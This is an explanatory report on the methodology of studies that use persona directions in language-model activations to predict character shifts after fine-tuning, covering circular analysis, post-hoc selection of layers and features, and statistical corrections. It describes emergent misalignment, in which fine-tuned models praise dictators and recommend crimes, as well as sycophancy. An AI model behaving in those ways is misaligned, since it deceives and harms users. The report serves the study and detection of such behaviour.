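# Circularity and post-hoc selection in studies that predict persona shifts after fine-tuning

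## How a persona direction is used to predict a change in behaviour

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to teach a model a task or a house style, but it sometimes also changes the model's character in unintended ways, such as making it flatter users more or give cruel advice. Since 2025, several research groups have claimed that they can predict these changes. They look for a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a character trait, measure how far the training data lie along it, and report that this measurement predicts how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

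Some of these forecasts may be genuine, but a forecast can also look successful because the researchers derived the predictor and the outcome from the same material, or because they chose the direction after seeing the outcome. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the details of the procedure as well as the correlation.

### Activations, traits and unwanted changes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to the list it received, and researchers call this running total the "residual stream". Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers. Each of its activations has 5,120 numbers and is therefore a point in a 5,120-dimensional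 space. A persona direction, which many papers call a "persona vector", is a direction in that space that researchers take to represent a character trait.

Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, is the unwanted change that attracts most attention. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with insecure code that had no comments disclosing the flaw. As Nadaf recounts, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect went away. A forecast from activations would be useful because someone reading through the insecure-code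 dataset for cruelty would find none.

The persona shift is the change in how strongly a model shows a trait from before fine-tuning to after it. It differs from "persona drift", the term *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses for a model sliding out of its usual character during one long conversation while its weights stay the same.

A persona direction found before training could help predict the effect of fine-tuning if fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along that direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, describes the simplest case, in which fine-tuning adds a constant vector $b = \alpha v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is the persona direction. Fine-tuning would then be the same operation as steering, in which researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model generates text.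 Anyone who could estimate $\alpha$ from the training data could predict how far fine-tuning would move the model along $v$. Whether real fine-tuning is close to this simple case is an empirical question.

### From a trait description to a direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2025, and later papers that reuse it describe its steps similarly. The first step is to define the persona in words. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) define each persona with a plain-language description and a rubric for scoring how strongly a response shows it.

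The description is the basis for contrastive prompts, which are pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to show its opposite. For the trait "evil", Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, tell the model to show evil intentions and focus on causing suffering in one set of prompts, and to be good in the other. They write five variants of each instruction and combine them with 20 questions chosen to bring the trait out. A typical question in this literature is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. The model answers under both kinds of instruction, which gives two sets of responses.

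A judge, meaning a language model that scores responses against a written rubric, then filters the piles. Wu and Henriksson keep a response only if GPT-4.1-mini gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the intended trait and coherence. This filter determines what the direction represents, since only text that the judge scores as evil can contribute to the evil side. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to produce examples whenever its instructions contained the word "evil", so the positive pile stayed empty and the standard method yielded no direction.

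For every surviving response the researchers average the activations over the response's tokens. Write $h_\ell^{(i)}$ for that average at layer $\ell$ in response $i$, and $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ for the two filtered piles for trait $t$. The persona direction is the difference between the two means:

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{i \in D_t^+} h_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{j \in D_t^-} h_\ell^{(j)}$$

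The formula appears in this form in Wu and Henriksson and in Zeng and colleagues. It does not isolate the trait, because any average difference between the piles ends up in $v$. For example, evil answers may also be shorter or blunter than kind ones, and $v$ would then include those differences too.

The formula gives one direction per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. Wu and Henriksson use one layer, at about half the model's depth, for every trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use layer 16 or layer 20 depending on the model and persona, citing earlier findings about which layers work best for steering. In their experiments on steering two traits at once, Zeng and colleagues use the layer that had most often produced the largest steering effect. That is sensible when the aim is to steer, but in a forecasting study, choosing the layer by its results would make the predictor depend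 on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

### Scoring the training data

With a direction in hand, a researcher can reduce any activation to a single number. The projection of an activation $a$ is its component along $v$:

$$p(a) = \frac{a^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

*Neural Transparency* (2025) uses this number as a "persona score" for chatbots, computed at the last token of the instructions a user has written for the bot. A positive value indicates more of the trait and a negative value less. The paper also reports that shorter instructions produced higher scores, so the score reflects more than the bot's character.

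To forecast fine-tuning, researchers project the training data. A training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ that the model will learn to imitate. Let $y'$ be the response the model already gives to the same prompt. The projection difference measures how much further the training response lies along the persona direction than the model's own response does:

$$\Delta p(x, y) = v^\top\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

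Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give this formula and attribute it to Chen and colleagues. The formula omits division by the length of $v$, which would rescale every score equally. Averaging the scores over the examples gives one number for the dataset.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answers can change which dataset looks more dangerous. Suppose the responses in one dataset project at 3.0 on average, and the model's own answers to those prompts at 2.8. In another dataset, the responses project at 1.5 and the model's own answers at −0.5. The first dataset ranks as more dangerous by raw projection, but the model would learn almost nothing new from it. Its projection difference is 0.2, compared with 2.0 for the second. Kowal and colleagues also test the faster raw version, which they call a vector filter, and point out the same weakness. It takes 57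 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference, because the model doesn't have to write its own answers.

They also offer a mathematical reason why the score might work, and the reason shows where it might fail. Their starting point is the influence function, an estimate of how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They take the activation along $v$ on some test prompt as the behaviour of interest. After replacing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with the identity, a common simplification, they arrive at

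$$\mathcal{I}_v \approx v^\top M \,\nabla_{a}\mathcal{L}(x,y), \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^\top$$

where $\nabla_a \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Each $J$ records how the activation on a prompt responds to changes in the model's weights. The matrix $M$ therefore describes how a weight change made for the training prompt carries over to the test prompt. Then they set $M$ to the identity as well, treat the remaining gradient as roughly proportional to the gap between the training response and the model's own, and reach the projection difference.

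Setting $M$ to the identity removes the test prompt from the calculation, so a dataset has the same projection difference whether researchers later ask the model about code or about dictators. But emergent misalignment is surprising because training on some prompts changes behaviour on unrelated ones. The derivation makes the score a reasonable guess at what an example teaches, but only experiments can show how far the effect extends to other prompts.

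### Fine-tuning and the behaviour score

Next the researchers fine-tune the model. Some update all its weights (full fine-tuning), while others use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Kowal and colleagues used LoRA on datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by score, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained, and checked whether the trait weakened or grew.

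Finally, a judge scores the new model's answers. One common measure is the average trait score from 0 to 100. Another is the percentage of answers that are misaligned. Following Betley and colleagues, many studies count an answer as misaligned if the judge gives it less than 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from all answers or only coherent ones. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated one of Betley's experiments and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, or 4.8% of all answers.

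The choice of evaluation questions also matters. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who study steering, evaluate on 20 neutral prompts that were not used to extract the direction. A forecasting study that reused the extraction questions would test the model on the same prompts that defined the trait.

The persona shift is the new model's score minus the old model's. The researchers measure this shift for several datasets, plot it against projection difference, and report a correlation, which is the usual evidence for the claim that the direction predicts the change.

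### Prediction, description and outcome

The procedure involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: a score computed from the data before training, how far the model has moved along the persona direction after training, and the behaviour score.

Only the data score can be a prediction, and whether it is one depends on how the researchers use it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, through the stages of a model's training. The researchers first measure at which stage the behaviour appears, then project each stage's dataset onto a sycophancy direction to work out why. They can compute such a score without a trained model if they take the direction from the base model, as they do in one check, but they use it to explain a result they already have.

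Data scores for different persona directions can also disagree. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training text that implant the same false facts in a model by different means. The study ran both through the base model and projected them onto eight persona directions. Sycophancy separated the two on all seven facts, dishonesty on four, and evil tended to point the opposite way. The paper calls sycophancy the hardest of these signals to interpret as a sign of misalignment. Eight directions give eight candidate forecasts, so it matters a good deal whether a study stated which one it would use before seeing the results.

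Movement along the direction is a description of a model that already exists. The "frozen-reader shift" in Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, is a clear example. They trained variants of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to give better personal advice and wanted to know whether the training had changed its character more widely. So they collected each variant's replies $y_{\theta i}$ and the original model's replies $y_{0i}$ to the same situations $x_i$, and ran both sets of text through the original model. With $a_0$ for the original model's activations and $v$ scaled to length one, the shift is

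$$\Delta_{\theta,v} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_i\left[(a_0(x_i, y_{\theta i}) - a_0(x_i, y_{0i}))^\top v\right]}{\mathrm{SD}_i\left[a_0(x_i, y_{0i})^\top v\right]}$$

Dividing by the denominator gives the result in standard deviations of the original model's replies. A variant that imitated advice from Reddit moved about 2.4 standard deviations along the "impolite" direction and 2.1 along the "apathetic" direction.

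Apart from the scaling, the frozen-reader shift is the projection difference with the fine-tuned model's reply in place of the training response. It can therefore be computed only after the fine-tuned model has written its replies, when a judge could read them directly. If the shift correlates with a judge's scores, then two measurements of the same text agree, which is useful to know but is not a prediction.

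Kumar and colleagues also measured movement by holding the text fixed and comparing the trained model's activations on it with the original model's. Lu and colleagues built a direction called the Assistant Axis by contrasting a model's default character with hundreds of roles it can play. Along this axis, one variant moved by about −0.06 standard deviations on the frozen-reader measure but about −0.63 on the fixed-text measure. A claim that a model "moved along the persona direction" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which model's activations were measured and on what text.

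The behaviour score is the outcome, the thing a forecast is supposed to get right. It needs no persona direction.

### Three sources of circularity

In this report, circularity means a dependence between predictor and outcome that the study's method creates, and that would exist even if the hypothesis were false. It can arise when a study reuses results, or when the predictor and outcome share definitions or instruments.

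A study reuses its results when it uses the outcomes to build the predictor. Suppose a team fine-tunes twenty models, scores them all, and then searches for the layer and trait whose projection difference best matches the scores. With 48 layers and seven traits, there are 336 candidates, and the best may match well by luck. This is post-hoc selection, which means choosing a direction, layer, sign or test after seeing the results it is meant to predict. A less obvious version is to build the direction from the fine-tuned model's own answers. Similar overlap happens in careful work. Kumar and colleagues state in their limitations that some of their steering tests included items they had used to fit the intervention.

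Circularity from shared definitions is harder to notice because it can occur without any data leaking. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies the problem in a neighbouring field, where researchers train models to describe how fine-tuning has changed them. Earlier studies picked a behaviour, built data to induce it, and asked the model to describe that same behaviour, so the induced behaviour and the one asked about "coincide by construction". The same can happen with persona directions if one description of "evil" shapes the contrastive prompts, the training responses and the judge's rubric. The training responses then project far along the evil direction, and fine-tuning only has to teach the model to imitate them for the judge to rate its answers as evil.

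The correlation between the data score and the persona shift can be very high even when the two are unrelated within each group of datasets. For example, a study might use ten datasets, five full of villainous answers and five ordinary. If the group means are six within-group standard deviations apart on both measures, and the measures are unrelated within each group, the expected correlation over all ten is still about 0.9. Someone who skimmed the files could have separated the two groups equally well. Demonstrating foresight would require ranking the datasets correctly within a group, or predicting a change that is not apparent in the training text.

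A prediction can appear to succeed because the same error affects both the persona direction and the evaluation. Suppose the judge scores curt answers as evil. Curt answers then pass the filter, so the direction points partly towards curtness. Curt training data therefore receive a high projection difference, and the fine-tuned model becomes curt. The same judge scores its answers as evil, which matches the prediction even though the model shows no malice. Using the same questions to extract the direction and to test the fine-tuned model can cause a similar problem if those questions favour one manner of answering.

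Circularity and post-hoc selection need different remedies. If researchers extract the direction before anyone fine-tunes the model, the model's later behaviour can't influence the extraction. But they can still choose among layers after fine-tuning, and they may still use the same definition or judge both to extract the direction and to measure the change in behaviour.

### Three studies with different designs

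Three preprints from 2026, papers posted ahead of peer review, bear on these problems from different sides.

Nadaf works with a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and extracts a persona subspace (a small set of directions, four per subject area) before any fine-tuning on harmful data. The model writes a response once, under neutral instructions, and Nadaf runs the same text through it twice, first after a description of the speaker as reckless and then after one of the speaker as cautious. The subspace therefore cannot pick up differences in wording between responses, as it can with the usual method. The main outcome is how much probability the model assigns to misaligned answers relative to aligned ones, with a judge as a second measure. Nadaf forecasts the result of training from the effect of the first training step on the main outcome, calculated from gradients, and uses the subspace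 for the interventions rather than the forecast.

Drake and Eberstadt study the Qwen2.5 family, mainly at 32 billion parameters, and ask whether the fine-tuning method changes the result. They train on insecure code or bad medical advice, with secure code and good advice as controls, and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning from the same starting weights. Their persona direction is the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned responses, estimated with cross-validation. After training, they project the change in the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts onto that direction, which is a description in the sense used above.

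Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, do without a persona direction as predictor. They fine-tune five models from several families on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measure how often each model shows the trait there and in other subjects, such as home repairs. Their prediction is a straight line between the two rates after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

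$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_{\text{ID}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\hat p_{\text{ID}}$ the rate in the training subject and $\hat p_{\text{OOD}}$ the rate elsewhere. Both rates are behaviour scores, so a user must fine-tune the model before forecasting how far the trait has spread. A side experiment on steering uses directions taken from an already fine-tuned model.

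## Choosing the direction after the shift is known

For a given direction, a projection difference depends only on the training data and the original model, so a researcher can compute it after fine-tuning and get the same number as before. But the choice of direction can still depend on the fine-tuned models. If the researcher picked the direction because it matched those models' scores, this is post-hoc selection rather than prediction, and the correlation between projection difference and persona shift will be too high.

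### How a search inflates the correlation

Suppose a team has fine-tuned ten models and measured the persona shift in each. Because ten models are a small sample, the correlation they observe for any candidate direction is the true correlation plus some error. If they had fixed one direction in advance, the error would be about as likely to lower the observed correlation as to raise it. Instead, they compute the correlation for many directions and keep the strongest. A direction can come out strongest because its true correlation is high or because its error happens to be large and favourable, so the chosen direction's observed correlation overstates its true correlation on average, even if every calculation is correct.

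Seven traits in a model with 28 layers give 196 candidate directions. Suppose that none of them has any relation to the shifts. To see how well the best one will do, take the ten projection differences for one candidate, subtract their mean and scale the list to length one. Do the same with the ten shifts. Each list is now a point on a sphere in nine dimensions, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two points. If the shifts are independent draws from a normal distribution, their point is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere, and the density of the correlation is proportional to $(1-r^2)^3$. Integrating gives the probability that one unrelated direction has an absolute correlation below $x$:

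$$F(x) = \frac{35}{16}\left(x - x^3 + \frac{3x^5}{5} - \frac{x^7}{7}\right)$$

If the 196 candidates are independent, the probability that all of them stay below $x$ is $F(x)^{196}$. The median of the best absolute correlation is the value at which this equals one half:

$$F(x)^{196} = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \approx 0.9965 \;\Rightarrow\; x \approx 0.82$$

Half of all teams that ran this search on noise would find a correlation of 0.82 or stronger, and about 7% would find 0.9 or stronger. If the teams had instead fixed the direction in advance, only about 0.4% would find 0.82 or stronger (a p-value of about 0.004).

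Real candidates are not independent. Activations accumulate from layer to layer, so the evil direction at layer 15 will usually rank the datasets much as it does at layer 16, and searching both adds little chance of finding a high correlation by luck. The best correlation that noise can produce is therefore lower than it would be with the same number of independent candidates. How much lower depends on the model and the datasets.

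| Independent candidates | How this number could arise | Median best absolute correlation, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One direction fixed in advance | 0.24 |
| 7 | Seven traits, all 28 layers equivalent | 0.56 |
| 28 | Seven traits, four distinct groups of layers | 0.70 |
| 196 | Seven traits, 28 independent layers | 0.82 |
| 588 | The same, with three token positions | 0.87 |

Overlap between the traits would lower these figures further. Using forty fine-tuned models instead of ten would also lower them considerably, to a median of about 0.45 for 196 independent candidates.

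### The choices that stay open

A team that always uses the evil direction to predict evil can't choose the trait, so it searches 28 candidates instead of 196. Emergent misalignment leaves more choice, because a model that praises dictators and gives reckless medical advice could count as evil, dishonest or careless. After seeing the results, a team can easily argue that whichever trait's direction predicted best was the natural one to use.

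Nearly every study leaves the choice of layer open. Drake and Eberstadt took their measurements in a band of late layers, which they say they chose based on a layer-by-layer profile of the effect. In that profile, movement along the persona direction rose only in models trained on insecure code, and mostly in the late layers. Choosing a band this way is reasonable for describing where an effect occurs, but measuring the effect in the same band on the same models probably overstates its size. This selection is less likely to explain their finding that full fine-tuning moved models the opposite way, since picking a band for a large positive effect has no obvious reason to produce a negative one elsewhere.

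Researchers who record brain waves may also be tempted to choose which time windows to analyse after seeing the data. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* quotes an earlier paper that reported choosing its windows "after inspection of difference waves", and commends it for being explicit. It adds that researchers more often alternate between looking at the data and analysing it for months, until they lose track of which came first.

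Researchers also choose the token position. *Neural Transparency* projects the last token of the instructions, whereas Wu and Henriksson average over the response. Both are defensible, but trying both doubles the number of candidates.

A subtler choice is the sign of the correlation. The calculation above used absolute correlations, so the team could accept a negative relation as readily as a positive one. If they had committed to a positive relation, the median best correlation would have fallen only from 0.82 to 0.79. The larger danger is that the team can explain either sign after seeing the result. They can take a positive correlation as evidence that the data pushed the model towards the trait, and a negative one as evidence that the model resisted or compensated.

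Finally, researchers can choose which models to count. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience in which a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet at first only by chance, so their activity would have risen without the treatment. Sorting fine-tuned models by their starting trait scores would produce the same false effect. Drake and Eberstadt report excluding one of four training runs from one of their experiments because it gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to estimate a direction. The result therefore describes only runs in which misalignment appeared.

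Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much this kind of freedom can matter in a related problem, finding the circuit (the subset of a model's internal connections) that produces a behaviour. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, on one small model and one language task. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim about the circuit, and two combinations picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The experiment studied circuits rather than persona directions, and Mahale wasn't trying to match an outcome. But when defensible settings disagree this much, a researcher who is trying to match one has many different results to choose from.

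### Double dipping in brain imaging

Neuroscientists debated this problem in 2009. A brain scanner records activity at roughly 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually analyse only a selected few in detail. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) objected to "double dipping", which means using the same data both to select voxels and to test a claim about them. Every measurement mixes a real effect with noise, so selection favours voxels whose noise agrees with the hypothesis. If researchers then test the hypothesis on the same data, that noise counts as evidence for it. The test is valid only if, when there is no real effect, its result would be independent of the selection.

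They demonstrated the problem with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions, then split the data into training and test halves. A simple classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement task from brain activity with more than 90% accuracy, when chance was 50%. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. After they corrected the selection, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and for the task on the real scans. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

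A persona study makes the same mistake if it picks the layer using all its fine-tuned models and then cross-validates only the regression that turns projections into forecasts. The models held out in each fold have already influenced the choice of layer.

A second demonstration shows that selection can bias a test even when the two use different comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. The second comparison should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but it did so in 20 of 100 simulations. Similarly, a team might choose a layer because it matches the average evil score and then report how well it predicts the percentage of misaligned answers. Both outcomes come from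 the same models, so the second is not an independent test.

To find out how common the practice was, they examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 papers (42%) and could not tell in another 20. They did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, because some claims may not have depended on the distorted result and many distortions may have been small.

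The analogy with persona directions holds for the basic mechanism, because both fields have many candidates and few independent cases. It is stronger when researchers fit a direction to the outcomes instead of picking one from a list. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a flat boundary in a 100-dimensional space can perfectly separate any 100 data points, even if they all come from the same distribution. With 5,120 dimensions and ten fine-tuned models, some direction will almost always reproduce all ten shifts exactly.

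The comparison with brain imaging fails in other respects. Much of the noise in a brain scan comes from the measurement, and repeating the scan reduces it. A language model gives the same activations each time it reads the same text, apart from small numerical differences, so the projections can be almost free of measurement noise. Chance enters through which datasets the team happened to fine-tune on, and measuring those datasets more precisely doesn't reduce it. A persona direction also has a meaning, which a voxel lacks. If the evil direction predicts evil behaviour better than the other six directions do, that is less suspicious than if an arbitrary direction had predicted it best. The 42% figure covers one year of brain imaging and is not an estimate of how many persona studies have the same fault.

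### A direction can exist before training and still be chosen afterwards

Papers on emergent misalignment often stress that the persona direction was already present in the original model. Every direction in the activation space exists before training, so this claim is interesting only if it means that the original model's activations already distinguish something along that direction. Even that would not rule out post-hoc selection, which depends on what the researcher knew when choosing the direction. A direction can be meaningful in the original model even though nobody would have picked it out without seeing a misaligned model.

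Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the best-known feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* this way. Working at OpenAI with GPT-4o, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training data, so its 2.1 million features do not depend on any later fine-tuning on bad advice.

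The selection of features from the dictionary does depend on knowing the shift. Wang and colleagues compared the original model with nine models they had fine-tuned on obviously incorrect answers and found to be misaligned. They ran the models on the same 44 prompts they used to score misalignment and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The feature they call the "toxic persona" was tenth in the original ranking by activation increase. They report that it distinguishes aligned from misaligned models among those they analysed.

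That separation alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. If there were nine misaligned and nine aligned models, a feature unrelated to misalignment would have a 1 in 48,620 chance of ranking every misaligned model above every aligned one. In a dictionary of 2.1 million independent features, about 43 would do so by chance. Real features are far from independent, and many are inactive on any given prompt, so this calculation only illustrates the scale of the problem. Wang and colleagues answer part of this concern well, since they found that a single misaligned model is enough to identify the most relevant features consistently. Choosing a feature on one model and checking it on the others would be a much fairer test, although the models would still share the 44 prompts. The paper also reports that the feature sometimes indicated misalignment before the ordinary evaluation detected any. That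 would be valuable for monitoring, but measuring it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

Searching differently can turn up different features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks for features whose activation fell, rather than rose, in misaligned models compared with controls. The feature whose activation fell most seems to represent an assistant persona, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 1%. The same kind of comparison therefore supports two explanations of the shift, that a toxic persona grew stronger and that a helpful one grew weaker.

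Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, note that the features whose activation changes most need not cause the behaviour. They instead ranked features by an estimate of how much each contributed to misaligned answers compared with aligned answers to the same prompts. Their top feature, which they call "provocative", responds to incendiary political writing. It also ranked first in a separate search for the causes of excessive agreement with users. This method needs only one model, but that model must already misbehave, so the features are still selected after the result is known.

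*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the before-and-after comparison in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Because similar themes recurred, the original finding is less likely to be a fluke of one model. But each search started from the misaligned model, so the results can't show that anyone could have identified the right feature in advance.

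Drake and Eberstadt tested directly whether a direction found after fine-tuning was already readable beforehand. They took the direction from models fine-tuned with LoRA, and tested whether a classifier could tell those models' misaligned answers from their aligned ones using the activations of the base model, which had not been instruction-tuned. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned answer scores higher than a randomly chosen aligned one, was about 0.89, and ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across four training runs. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC fell to that level when they shuffled the labels.

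The shuffled labels make it unlikely that the classifier merely exploited the large number of dimensions, so the test is good evidence that the base model already represents the difference. But the labels came from the answers of models that had already become misaligned. A researcher with only the base model wouldn't have had those answers to sort, and the AUC doesn't show that the researcher would have found the same direction. It also doesn't measure whether the direction predicts which datasets will cause misalignment.

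Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that some of the LoRA models that moved towards the persona direction had also been used to estimate it. The fully fine-tuned models and the controls trained on secure code played no part in estimating it, so their measurements are more independent. Directions estimated from separate LoRA runs were fairly similar, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so a team could easily take the direction from one run and measure movement in another.

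Nadaf avoided the problem by deriving the persona subspace from the model before fine-tuning, so nobody could have chosen it to match the outcome of a later fine-tune. Nadaf also set some thresholds in advance, including a maximum overlap of 0.30 between the shared persona subspace and one built from differences in writing style. The measured overlap was 0.182.

Extracting the persona subspaces before fine-tuning doesn't protect all of Nadaf's results from post-hoc selection. Some measurements, such as how sharply the loss curves around the persona structure, used a different object, built from the weight changes of published misaligned models. The choice of subspaces was also informed by earlier work. Other groups had already produced misaligned models with insecure code and reckless sports advice, and Nadaf extracted persona subspaces in both areas. Knowing which contrasts are likely to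 matter is a legitimate advantage, but it makes the choice less blind than "before any fine-tuning" suggests.

### Statistical corrections and what they cost

A team that has already searched over directions can still correct for the search. But most corrections need data, and persona studies often have only about a dozen fine-tuned models.

In sample splitting, the team chooses the direction on some of the models and computes the correlation only on the rest. If twelve models are split into two groups of six, the choice becomes very unreliable. Among 196 independent noise directions, the best absolute correlation over six models has a median of 0.95, so the team will usually choose a noise direction over a real one with a true correlation of 0.7. Testing on six models instead of twelve also raises the correlation needed for significance at the usual 5% level from 0.58 to 0.81. Even if the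 team chose the real direction, a test on six models would detect it only about a third of the time, compared with about three quarters for a test on twelve.

Cross-validation wastes less data. The team leaves out one model, chooses the direction using the other eleven, predicts the shift of the model left out, and repeats this for each model. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the whole selection must be redone from scratch each time. The drawback is that the chosen direction may differ between rounds, in which case the result evaluates the selection procedure rather than any single direction.

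Another approach keeps all twelve models together and requires a stronger correlation. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of candidates, so with 196 candidates it requires a correlation of about 0.87. That is too strict when neighbouring layers are nearly the same. A permutation test accounts for this overlap. The team shuffles the twelve shifts among the models, repeats the entire search, records the best correlation, and does this thousands of times. The best correlation in the real data should exceed at least 95% of those from the shuffled data. The test takes only computing time, but the team has to include every direction it tried, even those it abandoned early, and shuffle models that share a training dataset as a group. Comparing the selected direction with a single random one can't replace this test, because nobody selected the random direction for its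 performance.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, show that even a valid correction for the whole search may not be enough when the search picks the wrong candidate. In their simulations, a standard 90% confidence interval around the best of several candidates contained the winner's true value in 0.85% of cases when there was no real signal and in 88.8% when the signal was strong, so selection did the most harm when the evidence was weakest. They also simulated a search with one truly superior candidate, using Bonferroni intervals to correct for the whole search. These contained the true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate had won.

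They argue for a stricter standard, called conditional coverage, under which the interval must be right often enough among the cases in which the search picked this particular candidate. To achieve it, the researcher replaces the usual distribution of the statistic with its distribution given that the candidate won. For independent directions the idea gives a simple formula. If the best absolute correlation is $r_1$ and the runner-up's is $r_2$, the winner had to exceed $r_2$ to be selected at all, so its p-value is

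$$p = \frac{1 - F(r_1)}{1 - F(r_2)}$$

where $F$ is now the distribution for twelve models. A winner at 0.90 with a runner-up at 0.70 has a p-value of about 0.006. With a runner-up at 0.88, the same 0.90 has a p-value of about 0.42. The method uses every model for both selection and testing, but a close race between unrelated directions destroys almost all the evidence. Neufeld and colleagues concede that the conditional standard can sometimes remove virtually all statistical power, and that the weaker, overall guarantee may then be more realistic. Overlapping layers require a more complicated calculation than this one.

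### The case for searching

Researchers could reply that these objections would make discovery impossible. Nobody could have named in advance which of 2.1 million features would matter for emergent misalignment, and Wang and colleagues found one by looking. The statistician John Tukey defended exploration in the same way in 1969, asking, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" (quoted in Neufeld and colleagues).

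The reply is right about discovery. Kriegeskorte and colleagues agree that selective analysis is a powerful tool, and their policy lets researchers explore one part of the data freely if they keep another part for the test. They also recommend first considering an analysis without selection. A persona study could do this by publishing the full grid of 196 correlations, so readers can see whether the selected correlation is part of a broad region of similar values or stands alone among noise.

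The correlation that led a team to a direction is a reason to investigate it, but reporting that correlation as the accuracy to expect on the next dataset is misleading. To estimate that accuracy, the team can keep the direction fixed and test it on new fine-tuned models. This test is also less demanding than the original search, because a correlation of 0.58 across twelve new models would be significant, whereas the search over 196 independent candidates needed 0.87.

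## Prompts and training data that already contain the predicted behaviour

Testing a fixed direction on newly fine-tuned models removes post-hoc selection, but the prediction can still be almost uninformative. If a team writes the new training data to display a trait, the fine-tuned models will probably display it too, and any measurement that detects the trait in the data will correlate with the outcome. The team has then shown only that models learn a trait from data that display it, which was already expected.

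### One description, five uses

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the usual method to ten personality traits, such as "careless" and "compassionate". A language model uses a short description of each trait to write five pairs of contrastive prompts, forty questions meant to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. GPT-4.1-mini then uses the rubric to score the trait from 0 to 100.

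The prompts, questions and rubric all reflect the trait's definition. For empathy, one positive prompt in *Neural Transparency* asks for compassion and genuine care, while the matching negative prompt tells the model to stick to facts and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. One question asks how the model would support a close friend who has just lost their job. Under a rubric based on the same description, the compassionate answer would score higher.

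Suppose a team wants to know whether the empathy direction predicts the effect of fine-tuning. The quickest way to get training data is to give a language model the same description again and ask for a thousand compassionate replies. That single description has then shaped the contrastive prompts, extraction questions, evaluation questions, rubric and training data.

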